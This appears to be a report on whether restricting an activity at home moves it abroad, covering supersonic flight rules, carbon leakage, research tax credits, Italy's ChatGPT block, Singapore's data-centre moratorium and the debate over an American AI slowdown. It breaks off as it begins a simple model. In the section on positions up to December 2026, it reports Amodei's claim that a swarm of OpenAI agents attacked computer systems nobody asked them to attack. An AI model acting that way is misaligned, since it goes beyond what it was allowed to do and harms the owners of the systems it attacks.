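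Invention & Technology describes Concorde as an "incubator for Airbus", which is partly true. Sud Aviation, the French company that built Concorde in Toulouse, became a founding partner in Airbus and brought experience of sharing a complicated project with a foreign company. Concorde's pilots steered through electrical signals instead of purely mechanical links, and Airbus later used a digital version of these controls in its successful A320.

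Concorde and Airbus were less closely connected in Britain. The British Aircraft Corporation built Britain's half of Concorde, while Hawker Siddeley made the A300's wings, and the two companies didn't merge until 1977. Concorde also took public money and engineers that could have gone to the A300, and the British government left the Airbus project in 1969 while still paying for Concorde. Any benefit Airbus got from Concorde would probably have come even if Boeing had finished its prototypes.

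### The planned end of the overland ban

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and announced a proposed rule on 30 June 2026. The public could comment until 17 August, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). A bill in Congress would set legal deadlines for the change.

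The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. An operator could fly faster than sound over the United States if the sudden rise in air pressure at the ground was no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The FAA's competition for an American SST in the 1960s had allowed 1.5 pounds while cruising, almost 14 times as much. Operators could choose how to prove that they could meet the limit, and would no longer need permission for individual flights.

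An aircraft can meet the new rule by flying only slightly faster than sound at high altitude. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, so the shock waves bend upwards as they descend and, in the right weather, never reach the surface. The American company Boom Supersonic reported that its small test aircraft, XB-1, flew this way in early 2025 without an audible boom on the ground. Boom wants to build an airliner called Overture for about 60 to 80 passengers. Overture would have to fly well below its top speed over land to avoid a boom, so it would keep only part of its speed advantage on a flight across America.

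The FAA's proposal doesn't yet authorise routine commercial flights, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA proposes new path for overland supersonic flight*. The agency also needs a rule on take-off and landing noise, and Trump's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and anti-noise groups have signalled that they will oppose the change.

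NASA is testing a different solution with the X-59, a research aircraft whose long, thin nose spreads out the shock waves so they don't merge into a loud boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026. By November it had flown more than 40 times and reached about one and a half times the speed of sound, according to Antena 3's *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026). NASA expects people below to hear a thump about as loud as a car door closing.

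NASA has yet to test whether the X-59 is that quiet. dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* reported in September that another aircraft had accompanied the X-59 on every flight, and that its sonic booms had drowned out any noise from the X-59. NASA plans to measure the sound on the ground next and then fly over towns to find out what residents think. The FAA has proposed its limit before the results are in. If manufacturers can meet it, they will still have to persuade airlines that enough passengers will pay for the speed.

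## How much activity moves in studies of many countries and firms

Germany's reactors, Hoechst's insulin plant and the American SST are famous partly because they were controversial, so they may not be typical. Studies of hundreds of firms or dozens of jurisdictions give a better idea of the usual displacement rate D, the increase abroad divided by the cut at home. Outright bans are too rare and too varied for such studies, so most of the evidence comes from carbon prices and taxes on research.

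### What models predict for carbon prices

A carbon price at home can raise emissions abroad in two main ways. Domestic firms can lose orders to foreign producers or build their next plant abroad. Lower demand for fuel at home can also make fuel cheaper elsewhere, even if no factory moves.

Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed research on schemes that cap emissions and let firms trade allowances. In 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. Some of this spread comes from the type of model. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others, many of which covered only one fuel or industry.

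### What happened under actual carbon prices

Studies of what firms did after a carbon price took effect mostly find less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of international trade in goods and found no statistically significant effect.

In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) studied multinationals, where leakage should be easiest to find because these companies already have factories abroad and can shift production without building anything. They used emissions that 1,122 companies reported by region between 2007 and 2014. Of these, 261 owned plants under the EU's emissions cap. The cap exempts smaller plants, so the researchers could compare regulated companies with unregulated ones that also operated in Europe.

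If the regulated companies had been moving emissions abroad, the share of their emissions produced in Europe should have fallen relative to the same share for the other companies. It did not, and the researchers ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. Regulated companies also cut their emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they used the same cleaner methods everywhere.

This design can't detect an order that a German mill loses to a Turkish mill under different ownership, and allowances were cheap for much of the period. There is also some contrary evidence. African subsidiaries of European multinationals seem to have emitted more when their parent companies faced higher carbon prices. In work reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, imported 8% more carbon in goods from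 countries without targets. China's exports boomed in the same years, which makes the treaty's effect hard to isolate.

Investment responded more clearly than trade. In their four studies of investment, Chen and colleagues found a significant shift towards places without a carbon price. Chinese companies set up subsidiaries outside the regions with trial carbon markets, although the carbon price in those markets averaged only about $5 a tonne. Some also moved emissions to sister companies in uncovered regions. But in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, companies under local caps also cut emissions at sites the caps didn't cover.

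Leakage also occurs in electricity generation. Several northeastern US states cap emissions from their power stations, and utilities there responded partly by importing power from gas plants in neighbouring states. Some of this gas power replaced coal power, so total emissions could fall even though generation had moved. Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicted 45% leakage for California's similar scheme.

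### How free allowances can hide leakage

The EU has given factories in exposed industries most of their allowances for free. Suppose a mill emits 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and receives 90,000 free allowances. At €50 each, it pays €500,000 for the other 10,000, instead of €5 million for all 100,000. If the mill closes and its owner produces abroad, the owner avoids the €500,000 but gets no more free allowances for the mill. If the mill stays open, it still gains by cutting emissions, because it can sell any allowances it no longer needs.

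Free allowances can therefore cut emissions without driving factories away. But they make the small effects in European studies hard to interpret. Most studies of trade cover years when free allowances were generous, according to Chen and colleagues, so these studies can't show what firms would do if they had to pay for every tonne.

### Where companies do their research

Research might be easier to move than a steel mill. By 2006, 32 US states offered companies tax credits for doing research within their borders. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), the economist Daniel Wilson used data from 1981 to 2004 to test whether the credits created research or drew it from other states.

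When the after-tax cost of research in a state rose by 1%, companies eventually did about 2.5% less research there. When the cost in other states rose by 1%, research in the state rose by about 2.5%. Nearly all the research that a state's tax credit attracted therefore came from elsewhere in the country. If a state ended its credit, D would be close to 1.

Wilson's estimate of the national effect is precise only if nationwide influences on research, other than GDP and interest rates, follow a steady trend. When he allowed for a separate nationwide shock each year, the margin of error was about five times as wide, so most of the extra research could have been new rather than moved from elsewhere.

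Knoll, Riedel and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives*, found a similar pattern between countries. They counted patents at the sites of European multinationals from 2000 to 2012, giving more weight to important patents and assigning each to the place where its inventors worked. A 1% rise in the tax cost of research in a country lowered patenting there by about 1%, while a similar rise at a company's other sites increased patenting there by about as much. They could not rule out that the worldwide effect was zero, but they did not show that it was. They also cite historical work on US patents by Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues, which found no sign that companies moved research between states because of taxes.

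Scientists respond to taxes too. Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, followed American scientists in the top 5% by number of patents between 1977 and 2010. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of these scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8%. Few of them move in any year, so the effect on a state's total builds slowly. Moretti and Wilson estimate that when New York cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006, it gained about three more of these scientists a year, or 2.6% more after ten years.

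Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied something closer to a ban. American companies use H-1B visas to hire skilled foreigners, and in 2004 the annual cap on new ones fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Glennon compared companies that the cap affected more with those it affected less. She also studied years when the government distributed visas by lottery, which made it random which companies went short. Both methods showed that companies short of visas hired more people at their foreign offices and opened offices in new countries. The growth was mostly in Canada, India and China, and among companies that relied heavily on the visas, including those that did a lot of research.

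The visa study covers only multinationals, but these do about 80% of American research and development, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring*. The result shows that a limit on quantity, like a tax, can move skilled work abroad. However, the cap restricted whom companies could hire in the United States, not what they could work on.

### From taxes to bans

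A tax gives a firm a reason to move only if moving costs less than paying the tax. The firms that leave are therefore the most mobile, so researchers can infer little from how these firms respond about how others would.

Suppose a country has ten laboratories of equal size. A tax drives out the two that can move cheaply, and they continue their work abroad, so D is 1. Under a ban, all ten must move or close. If five move and five close, and no foreign laboratory takes up the lost work, D is 0.5. The ban sends more research abroad than the tax does, but that research is a smaller share of what the country loses. Some work does end instead of moving. BASF, for example, stopped developing its starch potatoes altogether.

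A ban could also produce a higher D than a tax if foreign rivals expand to serve the customers of the firms that closed, so the tax studies don't give a number that applies to bans. Wilson's estimate is especially likely to be too high for a national ban, because moving from Ohio to Texas takes no visa and little new legal advice. A company may also wait out a ban instead of moving if it expects the next government to lift it.

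Some findings should still apply to a ban. Companies with sites abroad can move work sooner than companies without them. Knoll and colleagues found a larger effect when a company's sites were close together, and the same would probably be true after a ban. Research spending, patents and scientists' moves took time to respond fully to taxes, so a small change in the first year or two of a ban is weak evidence that little will move.

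Another result from Moretti and Wilson is useful for designing restrictions. Some states tax a company according to how much it sells there, regardless of where its employees work. Corporate taxes in those states had no effect on where star scientists moved, since a company could not lower its tax by moving them.

### The EU's border charge

A restriction on production can work in a similar way if it also covers imports. European governments banned fracking and most GM planting but did not ban the imports, and they imported fracked gas and GM soy instead. For carbon, the EU has tried to cover imports with its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, in force since January 2026. It applies to iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to that of EU allowances. They can deduct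 any carbon price the producer has already paid.

The charge grows as the EU withdraws free allowances from its own factories. In 2026, EU factories still receive 97.5% of their former free allocation, and importers get an equivalent reduction in the charge. Both fall to zero by 2034. The table compares a typical EU mill with a dirtier foreign one, assuming free allowances based on 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a constant carbon price of €80.

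| | CO₂ per tonne of steel | Carbon cost in 2026 | Carbon cost in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU mill | 1.4 tonnes | €2.80 | €112 |
| Foreign mill selling to the EU | 2.0 tonnes | €50.80 | €160 |

In 2026 the free share covers 1.365 tonnes (97.5% of 1.4), so the importer pays for the remaining 0.635 tonnes. If the foreign mill had paid a carbon price of €10 at home in 2034, or €20 per tonne of steel, the importer would owe €140. Without the border charge, the EU mill would pay €112 per tonne that year and its foreign rival would pay nothing.

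The charge has several gaps:

- It gives no rebate on exports, so an EU mill selling to Egypt bears a carbon cost that its competitors may not.
- A foreign company with one clean mill and one dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without cutting its emissions.
- It leaves out most finished goods, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making machines abroad from cheaper steel. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add about 180 products made largely of steel and aluminium.
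- It does little about leakage through cheaper fuel.

The incentive to avoid a carbon price may be small, at least for cars. Quirion (2019) cited estimates that a carbon price of €30 would raise steel prices by 11% but add only about €90 to the cost of a car.

Evidence of the charge's effect is thin because nobody has paid it yet. Certificates for 2026 imports go on sale in February 2027, and importers have until the end of September 2027 to settle their accounts. Importers already have to plan for the cost, but a fall in imports in early 2026 could also mean that buyers stocked up in 2025. Changes in steel imports will be especially hard to interpret because the Commission also proposed much tighter import quotas, with a 50% tariff above them. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges lowered leakage by about 8 percentage points, which would leave most of the 27% average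 leakage in place.

The earliest visible response to the EU's border charge may be in other countries' laws. A government that charges its own exporters for carbon keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. In 2025 Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its national one to steel, cement and aluminium. The border charge was probably a strong motive for Turkey, which sells over 40% of its exports to the EU, but China had planned its extension for years. If the charge made either country act sooner, it reduced emissions abroad and so lowered D.

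### What raises or lowers D

Transport costs affect how much production moves abroad. A €30 carbon price would raise the price of cement by 28% and that of aluminium by 20%, according to Quirion's figures. Despite the larger price increase, inland cement plants have some protection, because cement is worth so little per tonne that hauling it far inland can cost more than the carbon price. Aluminium is worth many times more per tonne, so transport costs protect it less. Electricity can cross state lines at almost no cost until the transmission lines are full, which helps explain the high leakage in American power markets.

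**Sunk capital.** A company that has already paid for a blast furnace will usually keep running it as long as sales cover the running costs. The effect comes later, when the furnace needs replacing and the company builds the new one abroad. This may be why researchers find a clear effect on investment but little on trade. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that, among German companies, the increase in foreign investment was concentrated in a small group with less capital tied up in plant. A study that ends after five years will therefore tend to underestimate D in heavy industry.

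**Size of the home market.** *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) estimated that a carbon tax in Denmark alone would have a leakage rate of about 70%. Danish firms face many competitors just across the border. Some of the leakage may also come from the EU cap, which lets other countries use allowances that Danish firms give up. Leakage is lower when larger groups of countries act together. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, it fell by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covered. In one of those models, leakage through industry dropped from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts.

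A producer gains less by leaving a country if it can't sell its goods back there. This fits the contrast between GM soy, which Europe kept buying, and GM wheat, which it might have refused. But closing a market deters only producers who need it. If the EU had refused GM soy, growers in Brazil could still have sold to China.

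## What moved when governments restricted AI services and data centres

No country is known to have used a law to stop the training of a frontier AI model. Training builds a model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of chips, often for months. Governments have instead restricted the use of finished models, the building of data centres and the release of AI products. These measures are small and mostly recent, but they affect the same companies and machines that a limit on training would.

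### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of this data to train its models. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The block lasted four weeks, until 28 April.

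Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement of 12 April, set out the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object, screen out children and name a different legal basis for training on users' data, but it did not have to stop training. The order restricted use only in Italy, where OpenAI had no laboratory to move.

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On Google's scale of 0 to 100, Italian searches were 52 points above the expected level on the first working day and 21 points above it on average that week. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.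 The paper has no daily figures for VPN use itself. Someone in Milan using a Swiss VPN appears to be in Switzerland, so foreign traffic can rise after a block even if nobody has moved.

### Whether Italian programmers produced less

Three estimates of the block's effect on programmers use public activity on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
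|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period after the block began | First two working days | First four working days | All four weeks, and four weeks after |
| Overall result | Releases down about 50% among developers with an employer or other affiliation | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
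| Less experienced developers | No clear pattern | Output up 8–9% | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% figure is much weaker than it sounds. It covers only releases, which are packaged versions of a program ready for others to download. Other measures of output did not change significantly, and neither did releases by unaffiliated developers. On an average day, about 2.4% of the affiliated developers published a release. The sample had roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so a 50% fall means about a dozen fewer published a release each day. The margin of error runs from about 10% to 90%, and the effect had disappeared by the third working day.

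The result changed when Kreitmeir and Raschky used a larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which replaces their earlier paper, found no significant overall change in output, but Italian developers resolved about a third fewer reported bugs and requests. Those who had joined GitHub since 2017 became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down. After they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, the rise in the acceptance rate remained clearly significant, but the fall in resolved bugs and requests did not.

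Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners, who they think had come to rely on ChatGPT. Their estimate of the fall in output for all developers may be somewhat high, because Italian output was already falling relative to French and Portuguese output before the block. Measured against the last four weeks before the block, instead of all eight, the fall is about 4%.

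Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by about 8% in the first week, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall over nearly the same days, so the length of the studies doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies also define beginners differently and use different main measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, whereas Bonabi's team counted how much each one did. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar patterns when they count actions too. The evidence is consistent with a modest loss or none.

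Italians also had alternatives to ChatGPT, because the block left much of the technology behind it available. They could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code with an OpenAI model, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on one. An Italian programmer put up a substitute called PizzaGPT, which sent users' questions to OpenAI's models through the company's paid service for developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible too, but Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023, or Claude until May 2024.

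None of these studies shows programming work moving to other countries. If some work did move to the comparison countries, it would make Italy's loss look larger than it was.

Financial analysts provide slightly better evidence of a shift. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian and foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the Italians used less AI and published fewer earnings forecasts relative to the foreigners, which could happen even if the foreigners published no more than before. The paper also found less accurate forecasts and a wider gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares, both signs of a less well-informed market. If foreign analysts had fully made up for the missing Italian work, the market should have suffered less.

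The order had some effect outside Italy. By the time service resumed, OpenAI had begun letting users keep their conversations out of its training data, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reported, and it offered this setting worldwide. Other European regulators were also asking questions, so the change can't be credited to Italy alone. The Italian authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, but a Rome court annulled that order in March 2026 because the authority lacked jurisdiction, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

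The episode offers almost no evidence about whether training would move. OpenAI trained its models outside Italy before and after the order, and Italy was a small part of its market.

### Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

A limit on data centres is closer to a limit on training, because developers need data centres to train models as well as to run them. Singapore stopped allowing new data centres in 2019 because of their electricity use and emissions. It had about 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity in 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). In 2022 the government replaced the moratorium with a cap of 60 MW of new capacity a year, in projects of 10 to 30 MW, according to iTNews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*.

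Developers turned to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. The published figures show very fast growth, but most either combine operating and planned data centres or come with no explanation of what they include.

| Place and date | Capacity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Johor, 2019 | 10 MW | Not stated |
| Johor, 2022 | 1,300 MW | Not stated, but probably mostly planned |
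| Johor, February 2024 | Over 1,500 MW | Running, under construction, committed and early-stage |
| Johor, 2024 | Over 1,800 MW | Not stated |
| Batam, 2024 | 285 MW | Not stated |

The first two figures are from Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential*, the third is from the market-data firm DC Byte (2024), and the last two are estimates by the research firm BMI, reported in Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report*. The 1,300 MW was very likely not all running in 2022, because DC Byte's total for early 2024 was only slightly higher and included early-stage projects.

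Singapore's existing data centres mostly stayed where they were while new construction moved abroad, although The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a "rapid migration" of data centres from the country. In likely examples named by iTNews Asia, the Chinese operator GDS announced 54 MW in Johor and 28 MW in Batam, and Singapore's Data Centre First announced 30 MW in Batam. An industry observer linked these plans, 112 MW in all, to the difficulty of building in Singapore.

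Much of Johor's growth probably had causes other than the moratorium. If Singapore would otherwise have expanded by 15% a year from 1,000 MW, it would have added about 520 MW over three years, or 40% of the growth reported in Johor. If the moratorium had caused all of that growth, the displacement rate D would have been about 2.5. A rate above 1 is possible, because land and power are cheaper in Johor and a company might build a bigger site there than in Singapore. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) describes several campuses planned for over 100 MW each, far more than Singapore now allows for one project.

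Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) dates developers' interest in Johor to the moratorium but attributes the growth mainly to the state's location, land and cheap power. Demand for AI computing also surged worldwide after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Chinese companies had a further reason to rent computers in Malaysia, since American export controls kept the best chips out of China. Batam, which is also close to Singapore and was just as open to companies that Singapore turned away, attracted less than a sixth as much capacity as Johor. The moratorium seems to have pushed projects out of Singapore, while conditions in Malaysia largely determined where they went and how big they became.

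Even partial displacement could have defeated the climate aim of Singapore's moratorium. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, emitting about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Johor's grid relies heavily on coal and emits 0.7 to 0.8 kilograms. A data centre in Johor causes almost twice the emissions of one in Singapore, so the moratorium would have raised the world total if D, the share displaced, was much above 0.5. The moratorium did save scarce land and electricity in Singapore, whatever happened in Johor.

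Singapore announced 300 MW of additional data centre capacity in 2024, and a second round of applications, for at least 200 MW, closed in March 2026, according to Mallesons' *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application (DC-CFA2)*. The extra capacity is unlikely to make companies abandon new buildings in Johor. Johor has also become more selective. To protect its water and power supplies, it had rejected almost a third of applications by late 2024.

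Singapore's experience suggests that new computing capacity for AI training can move abroad within a few years if land, power and permission are available there. Training may be easier to move than many other uses because the computers needn't be near customers. But Singapore limited data centres regardless of what they were used for, so a company based in Singapore could still legally train a model in Johor. A law against training could also forbid companies based in the country from training models abroad.

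### Dublin, the Netherlands and American states

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to consider two things before connecting a data centre: whether the area was short of power and whether the centre could generate its own. The national operator, EirGrid, then accepted almost no new applications around Dublin and expected this to last until 2028. Projects with existing contracts went ahead, and data centres' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, so the limit slowed future growth without reducing existing use.

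Some developers planned to stay in Ireland and generate their own electricity using gas from the network. In December 2025 the regulator again allowed data centres to connect to the grid, provided they supply enough generation or storage of their own. Cloud companies expanded in Spain, Italy and the Nordic countries, but they were growing almost everywhere. A data centre in Madrid that serves Spanish banks would probably have been built there anyway. The amount displaced from Dublin is unknown.

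Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer paused new data centres for a year in 2019. In February 2022 the Dutch government barred the largest ones (over 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 MW) from most of the country.

The best-known Dutch case is a huge data centre that Meta planned at Zeewolde. Meta suspended the project in late March 2022, after the Senate objected to the sale of state land, and later dropped it. Two weeks before the suspension, Meta had announced a data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. Meta must have been planning the Spanish site well before it gave up the Dutch one, so it may have wanted both, even though the timing suggests that the project moved.

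Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and other US states have considered or adopted limits. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so these measures are too recent to have changed where completed ones are located. Applications in neighbouring states will change sooner, but they can be an unreliable measure because developers often apply in several places for a single project. Displacement between states could well be high, as Wilson's estimates for research tax credits suggest, so a pause in Texas alone is a poor guide to the effects of a national limit.

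### AI products that reached the EU late

Companies have released several AI products later in the EU than in the United States. In most cases no regulator had banned the product, and the company chose to wait while it dealt with EU rules. Bonabi and colleagues give the EU release dates for Bard and Claude.

| Product | First public release | EU release | Delay | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
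| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Talks with privacy regulators |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | EU competition rules for large platforms |

The companies themselves gave these reasons for the delays, and Apple and Meta were campaigning against the rules they blamed. Some of the delay was probably ordinary, since companies often launch in American English first and add countries as they translate the product and find enough computing power. OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU and Britain on the same day in February 2025, almost three months after its American release, even though Britain had left the EU. Meta's dispute with the Irish regulator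 began in June 2024, so it can explain at most the second half of the delay to Meta AI.

In all four cases sales were delayed, but there is little sign that development moved. The companies had built these products mainly in the United States, so they had few developers in Europe who could move away because of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up research teams in Zurich in 2024. Switzerland is outside the EU, but OpenAI also opened offices inside it, in Dublin, Paris and Munich. But the companies were expanding quickly everywhere, and they might have hired more Europeans under looser rules.

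Meta's dispute came closest to restricting training. At the Irish regulator's request, Meta stopped its plans to train on public posts by adults in the EU, and it did not start using them until May 2025. In the meantime it kept training on other data and released several new models, though the lack of EU posts may have made them slightly worse at European languages.

Meta went further with its Llama models that handle images as well as text. From September 2024, its licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using these models directly, though they could use products that others had built with them. European developers could switch to a French alternative from Mistral, which would be domestic substitution. They could also switch to a Chinese one from Alibaba, which would move business from one foreign supplier to another, as when Spanish traders replaced American maize with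 Ukrainian.

Rules on releasing AI models can still influence training if they apply regardless of where the models were trained. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to document how they trained them and to assess the risks of the most powerful ones. Like the EU's border charge on steel, these duties apply to anyone who sells in Europe, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its training to Texas or Johor.

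## What the cases can and cannot say about a national AI slowdown

Italy's order and the EU's rules affected AI products, while the companies kept training new models elsewhere. In a national slowdown, a government would restrict the training itself, making its companies stop developing more capable models for a time or develop them more slowly. The debate is mostly about the United States, whose companies build the most capable models. If a country well behind the United States, such as Italy, stopped, the most capable models would improve almost as fast as before.

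### The case against stopping alone

President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the need to stay ahead of China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

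Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a more careful version of the argument, although he wants AI companies to slow down. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because after that Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it.

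The argument is strongest when it includes what happens after the United States loses its lead. The new leader might take fewer precautions, and an accident with its AI could harm Americans as much as one at home. If AI systems also help to build their successors, the United States might not be able to catch up, in which case it would have given up its influence over the technology in exchange for a few months' delay.

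Most of this argument is about AI development that would continue abroad rather than development that would move there. Chinese companies are already developing advanced models, and the argument does not depend on an American stop giving them extra staff, money or customers.

### Positions up to December 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The think tank IFP later put the number at over 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask it to stop alone.

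In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing AI development: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed first putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and finally seeking agreement with governments such as China's.

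He followed this on 30 November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but still argues for a slower pace. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Smaller research projects continued. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

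Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported.

Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. It adds that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. However, Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

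Neither the American nor the Chinese government has used regulation to slow AI, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. American policy could change after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, since their leaders have called for an AI bill. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a cool response from Trump.

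China's position on slowing down is harder to establish. Qi, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. They called for more coordination between major economies and for open, inclusive governance. These are not government statements, and they don't show whether China would slow down if the United States did. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both governments to discuss the speed of development at their September talks.

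### Why some researchers think restraint can work

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenged the assumption that nobody can slow AI. She listed technologies that people had held back despite their economic value, including nuclear energy, fracking and GM food. She also argued that a race makes sense only if the winner can control what it builds. If an AI would kill everyone whichever country built it, a country gains nothing by building it first.

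Her second argument is stronger than her list. American fracking and GM soy grew enormously while European governments restricted both, so those examples show that a country can restrain itself, but not that it can hold back other countries.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects cases closer to an arms race. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas thinks people underestimate how common such restraint is because they forget the weapons that states didn't build. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

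He doesn't conclude that restraining AI would be easy. In his cases, countries found it easier to stop alone when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not prove worthwhile and had no profitable uses in the meantime. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. These conditions are weaker or absent for AI, which several companies already sell.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that research rarely moves abroad after regulation suppresses it. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which took a long time to gather the people, money and customers it needs. On this view, American nuclear regulation seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide, and countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970.

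That argument works best when no other country has a strong centre. West German drug companies could go to Massachusetts or California because American biotechnology was already ahead. China likewise already has companies that build advanced AI models, so it wouldn't need to recreate Silicon Valley if the United States stopped. But it might struggle to progress as quickly without new American work to learn from.

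### A simple model of a leader that stops

Suppose the leading country stops for T months. A follower is L months behind and advances at v times the leader's former pace, so a v of 0.5 means half as fast.

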